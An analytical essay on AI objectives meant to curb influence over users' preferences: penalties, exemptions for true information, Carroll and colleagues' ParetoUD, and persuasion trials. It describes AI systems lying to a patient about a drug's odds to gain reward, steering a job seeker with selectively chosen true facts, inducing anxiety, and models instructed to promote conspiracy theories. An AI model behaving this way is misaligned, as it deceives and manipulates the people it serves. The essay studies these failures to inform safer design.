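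Penalizing good and bad influence at the same rate doesn't discourage them equally. Suppose a health assistant funded by advertising can gain 4 points by getting a user to take up running, or 6 by getting them hooked on an energy drink, and either change would shift the user's preferences by 0.5 units. Promoting running stops raising the assistant's score when the penalty reaches 8 points per unit, and promoting the drink stops raising it at 12. At a penalty of 10, the assistant no longer promotes running but still promotes the drink. When harmful influence raises the score more than helpful influence does for the same shift in preferences, as it may when the score is sales or engagement, a rising penalty removes the helpful influence first.

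### Exempting what people learn

An obvious fix is to exempt changes that happen because the person learned something true. Designers using a penalty would treat these changes as safe shifts, while designers using a path-specific objective would let the system benefit from effects that pass through accurate beliefs.

Suppose a patient values a cure at 100 points and the side effects of a drug at −30. She believes the drug has a 10 percent chance of working, so taking it is worth $0.1 \times 100 - 30 = -20$, and she refuses. The real chance is 60 percent, which makes the drug worth 30. If a doctor tells her this, she will want the drug, though she values health and dislikes side effects as much as before. Economists and philosophers sometimes call her preference about the drug *derived*, because it depends on her beliefs, and her wish for health *fundamental*. The exemption would cover only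 changes in derived preferences, so designers would still penalize changes in fundamental ones.

To apply it, designers have to separate beliefs from preferences, and they can't do this from people's choices alone. The patient would also refuse the drug if she knew the real odds and dreaded the side effects. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that existing methods for learning preferences generally assume people have full information when they give feedback. Such a method would record the patient's mistake as a dislike of the drug, and the doctor's correction as a change in what the patient wants. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to call this a change in her reward function, but they doubt that designers can fully separate beliefs from preferences. They use the term "cognitive state" partly so that they don't have to make that separation.

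Designers could ask people what they believe. This would help in the patient's case, but less when facts gradually change what someone cares about. A woman who learns that a new road will pass her house may start going to planning meetings to oppose it. After a year, she may care about local politics for its own sake. The change started with true information but also came from habit and new friendships, so a designer would have to decide how much of it to exempt.

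### Scoring by correct beliefs

Carroll and colleagues argue that if designers could model beliefs separately, they would want an objective that the system cannot raise by making those beliefs worse. They suggest scoring every step by how the person would rate it if their beliefs were correct.

Under this objective, the patient's drug is worth 30 points whatever she believes, so honest advice that leads her to accept it raises the score from 0 to 30. If the drug really had only a 10 percent chance of working, a chatbot that convinced her it had a 60 percent chance would score −20 when she took it. The system no longer gains by deceiving people into choices that are bad for them.

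The system can still gain by deceiving people into good choices. Suppose the patient hears the true figure and hesitates. The system would earn its 30 points by telling her that the chance of a cure is 95 percent, because the score depends on the treatment she receives, not on why she agreed to it. Designers could prevent this if they knew that a well-informed patient would object to the lie by more than 30 points. Otherwise they need a separate rule against deception, such as the epistemic integrity limit in *Constructive Alignment*.

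Correct beliefs also don't protect everyone from harm. Derek wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy, so telling him it will make him miserable might not change his ambition. An assistant that scored his life by his original preferences and correct beliefs could still push him into poetry.

### How true statements can steer

A system can mislead someone without saying anything false. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move to another city for a job. Ten equally important facts bear on the decision, five for moving and five against. She knows none of them and rightly assumes that the case is balanced. An assistant paid by the employer tells her the five in favour. She now knows half of the facts, but if she takes them for a fair sample, she will wrongly conclude that the case for moving is overwhelming.

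An exemption based on checking each statement separately would allow this. Checking her overall judgment would catch it, but the designers would then have to know the right judgment, which comes close to making the decision for her.

A less demanding check would be to tell her the five missing facts and see whether she changes her mind back. If she still wants to move after hearing the case against, the designers have better grounds for exempting the change. If she drops the idea, the assistant's selection of facts produced it. Somebody would still have to find the missing facts, which is harder for a career than for a list of ten. A second AI system instructed to argue the other side could find some of them, though it could be selective too.

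### Allowing no influence at all

Designers could avoid sorting good influence from bad by ruling out both. Carroll and colleagues call one such objective *constrained real-time reward*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\xi^{\theta}\mid \pi) = P(\xi^{\theta}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\xi^{\theta}$ is the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The system satisfies the person as they are at each moment, but it may use only policies that leave every possible sequence of states exactly as likely as if it did nothing. This constraint is appealing because current satisfaction seems a sensible goal once the system can't raise it by changing the person.

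Carroll and colleagues list the best policy under each objective for five of their examples. Under this objective, the best policy is always inaction, if showing ordinary news counts as inaction in the clickbait example. That result is almost inevitable because each example offers only inaction and one or two actions that influence the person. But a system that books train tickets might do most of its job under the constraint.

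A tutor would break the constraint by giving a lesson that made a student even slightly more likely to enjoy maths. Because a cognitive state includes beliefs, the constraint can also rule out telling people facts that affect how they rate the system's actions, so the doctor could not tell the patient about the drug.

The constraint is also too loose in one respect, because it compares probabilities and not what happens to a particular person. Suppose a student has a 30 percent chance of coming to like maths if left alone, a 50 percent chance after an inspiring lesson, and a 10 percent chance after a dull one. A tutor that chose between the two lessons by tossing a coin would keep the chance at 30 percent and satisfy the constraint, even though either lesson would influence the student.

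### Letting every version of the person object

Carroll and colleagues also propose ParetoUD, an objective that allows some influence. It is the cautious rule under which the system left both Bob and Diana alone. It accepts only policies that are *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that every version of the person the system could bring about rates them at least as highly as having no system.

One example of what the constraint can permit involves Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either, or do nothing. The version of Taylor who cooks prefers cooking, and the version who teaches prefers teaching, but all versions agree that staying stuck is worst. The constraint therefore permits either kind of persuasion, whereas a constraint against all influence would leave Taylor stuck.

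One argument for ParetoUD is that it respects agreement among a person's different selves, which the ordinary real-time objective can override. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they value these at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone. But over three steps, a system maximising real-time reward influences the person twice and then stops, for a total of $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$, compared with 15 for doing nothing. ParetoUD rejects this plan because both selves rate it below inaction.

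The rule also never adds one version's points to another's, so designers don't need a common scale. They only need to know how each version compares a policy with the system's absence.

#### Where the rule is too cautious

Objections can accumulate quickly, as in the case of a tutor. Suppose a course has ten lessons, and the student will fail an exam without them. At first the student rates each lesson at −2 but passing the exam at 30, so the course is worth 10 overall. A version of the student who had come to enjoy maths would rate each lesson at 3 and the course at 60, so both versions approve of the course.

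Now suppose the tutor could teach so badly that the student gave up on school. That version of the student would rate each lesson at −2 and passing the exam at only 5, so the course would be worth −15. The rule counts this version's objection even if the tutor would never teach that way, because it covers every version of the student that some policy could produce. If a system has more ways of changing people for the worse, more versions of them can block its help.

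Designers could add to the test a wiser version of the student, one that no teaching could produce. Carroll and colleagues note that this makes the test stricter, since a policy then needs that version's approval too. If no action passes, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for an app that would persuade people to change their religion, but less reasonable for a maths tutor.

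#### Where it is not cautious enough

The same paper gives an example where the rule permits influence that many people would reject. Someone aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than their target. They rate drinking one unit at −1. The system can make them anxious about dehydration, which raises their target to three units, so they drink two. Before the change, they would rate drinking two units at 0, because it meets their original target. Afterwards, they rate it at −5, because they still fall short of their new target and are also worried.

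The anxious version of the person would still rather drink two units than one, because it would worry either way and two is closer to the target. Every version therefore prefers what happens with the system to what happens without it, so the rule allows the system to make the person anxious. Carroll and colleagues list this as an optimal policy under ParetoUD and mark it as hard to judge. Under the real-time objective, the system would leave the person alone.

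Each version rates how much water the person drinks, but none rates becoming anxious. Designers could address this problem by including meta-preferences, though the system can change those too.

### Trials of helpful influence

In the 2024 trial with conspiracy believers, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false, according to *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary on the science news site Scimex. The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories they hadn't covered, according to Costello, Pennycook and Rand's data record for the trial.

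To find out why the conversations worked, the researchers then ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults, changing one feature of the conversation at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). Belief still fell when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, replaced it with a single tailored message, or instructed the model to inform people instead of persuading them. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the model to persuade without using facts or arguments.

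The version that only informed people roughly resembles an indifferent adviser, since its instructions didn't tell it to change anyone's mind. Its success suggests that some helpful influence can survive as a side effect of serving people honestly. But Costello and colleagues changed the model's instructions, not its training objective, and the model still had to supply counterarguments. The group had only 127 people, and the researchers chose group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss. They also measured belief in a factual claim, and a chatbot that isn't trying to change people may be better at correcting such a belief than at helping someone lose a taste for gambling.

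Two other studies are evidence against the explanation that people simply defer to a machine that seems neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when people perceived the AI as human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduced such beliefs despite being perceived as AI, not because of it.

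A chatbot can also use the same kind of conversation to do harm. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models told to mislead people raised belief in conspiracy theories, and that debunking had no inherent advantage in its average effect on belief. Debunking more often produced very large changes, however, and when the models complied with their instructions, it shifted what people were willing to post on social media about three times as much as misleading them did. The harmful effects were reversible. Still, a penalty based on the average size of the change in belief would be similar for both kinds of conversation.

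### Persuasion at a professional level

The amount of influence the exemption for information would allow depends partly on how well AI systems can argue for one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, each persuader argued for an assigned position on a British political issue. The AI systems moved people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

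In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence. Many people would call this helpful influence. The AI's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so if those facts were true, the exemption for information would cover the AI's influence. It would also cover influence in favour of a less worthy cause that had some true facts to support it.

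The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from how much it could say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited another version to human message lengths and writing speeds, that version made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also couldn't tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated ($r = 0.05$) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

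Developers who exempt true information therefore can't rely on users to report false statements and would have to check the claims themselves. They could also limit how fast a system argues, which requires no baseline and no model of anyone's preferences. But people who talked with the slower AI rated their learning about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, so the same limit would probably make a tutor worse at teaching.

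Most of the change in attitudes also faded. Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A penalty measured at the end of a conversation would apply in full both to a change that mostly fades by itself and to the weaker belief in conspiracy theories, which lasted at least two months. Measuring later would distinguish passing changes from lasting ones, but good teachers hope for lasting changes, so penalizing only those would penalize the best teaching most.

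### Rules about the means

Developers can also write rules about how their systems may influence people. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version (*Model Spec*, 2025), the company commits not to let its models be used to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. It also promises users of its own products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

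These commitments mostly concern how a system influences people and whether they can still decide for themselves. They don't limit how far someone's preferences may move. An honest tutor could turn a reluctant student into a mathematician without violating them. An app that used manipulation to shift a voter's opinion slightly would violate them, even though a distance penalty would be larger for the tutor because the student's preferences moved further.

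With a rule against manipulation, someone still has to decide whether the five true facts about the new job amount to manipulation. A developer could also forbid manipulation and still reward it when training the system.

Models also differ in whether they will mislead people when told to. In the study of models told to promote conspiracy theories, one model refused in the large majority of cases and gave highly accurate information. A model can therefore refuse one harmful kind of persuasion and still help people correct their beliefs. But refusing is easier when a request openly asks the model to mislead than when an employer asks an assistant to mention a job's good points.

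### How to find out what each remedy would cost

A trial with AI tutors could measure how much each remedy reduces helpful influence. Researchers would train three copies of the same tutoring model. The first would earn points for the student's exam marks. The second, a path-specific copy, would earn points only for improvements in marks that don't come from changes in the student's interest in the subject. The third would earn points for marks, minus a penalty for changing that interest. Researchers would then randomly assign students to the copies for a school year and measure their marks and interest at the end of the year and again some months later.

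If students of the path-specific tutor became about as interested as students of the ordinary one, indifference would do little harm, because good teaching would produce the interest anyway. If they became much less interested, that would mean the tutor needed an incentive to inspire them, and designers would have to reward it for doing so and find another way to rule out bad methods. Testing the penalized copy at different penalty weights would show whether any weight keeps most of the benefit.

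A separate experiment could test the exemption for true information. One assistant would give people ten true facts supporting one side of a decision, and another would give ten split evenly between the sides. Afterwards, everyone would hear the facts their assistant had left out. If the people who first heard only one side mostly kept their new preference, choosing which true facts to give would be less dangerous than it seems, and designers could exempt true information with few further checks. If most of them changed their minds back, the exemption would allow a lot of steering, and designers would have to check what a system leaves out as well as what it tells people.
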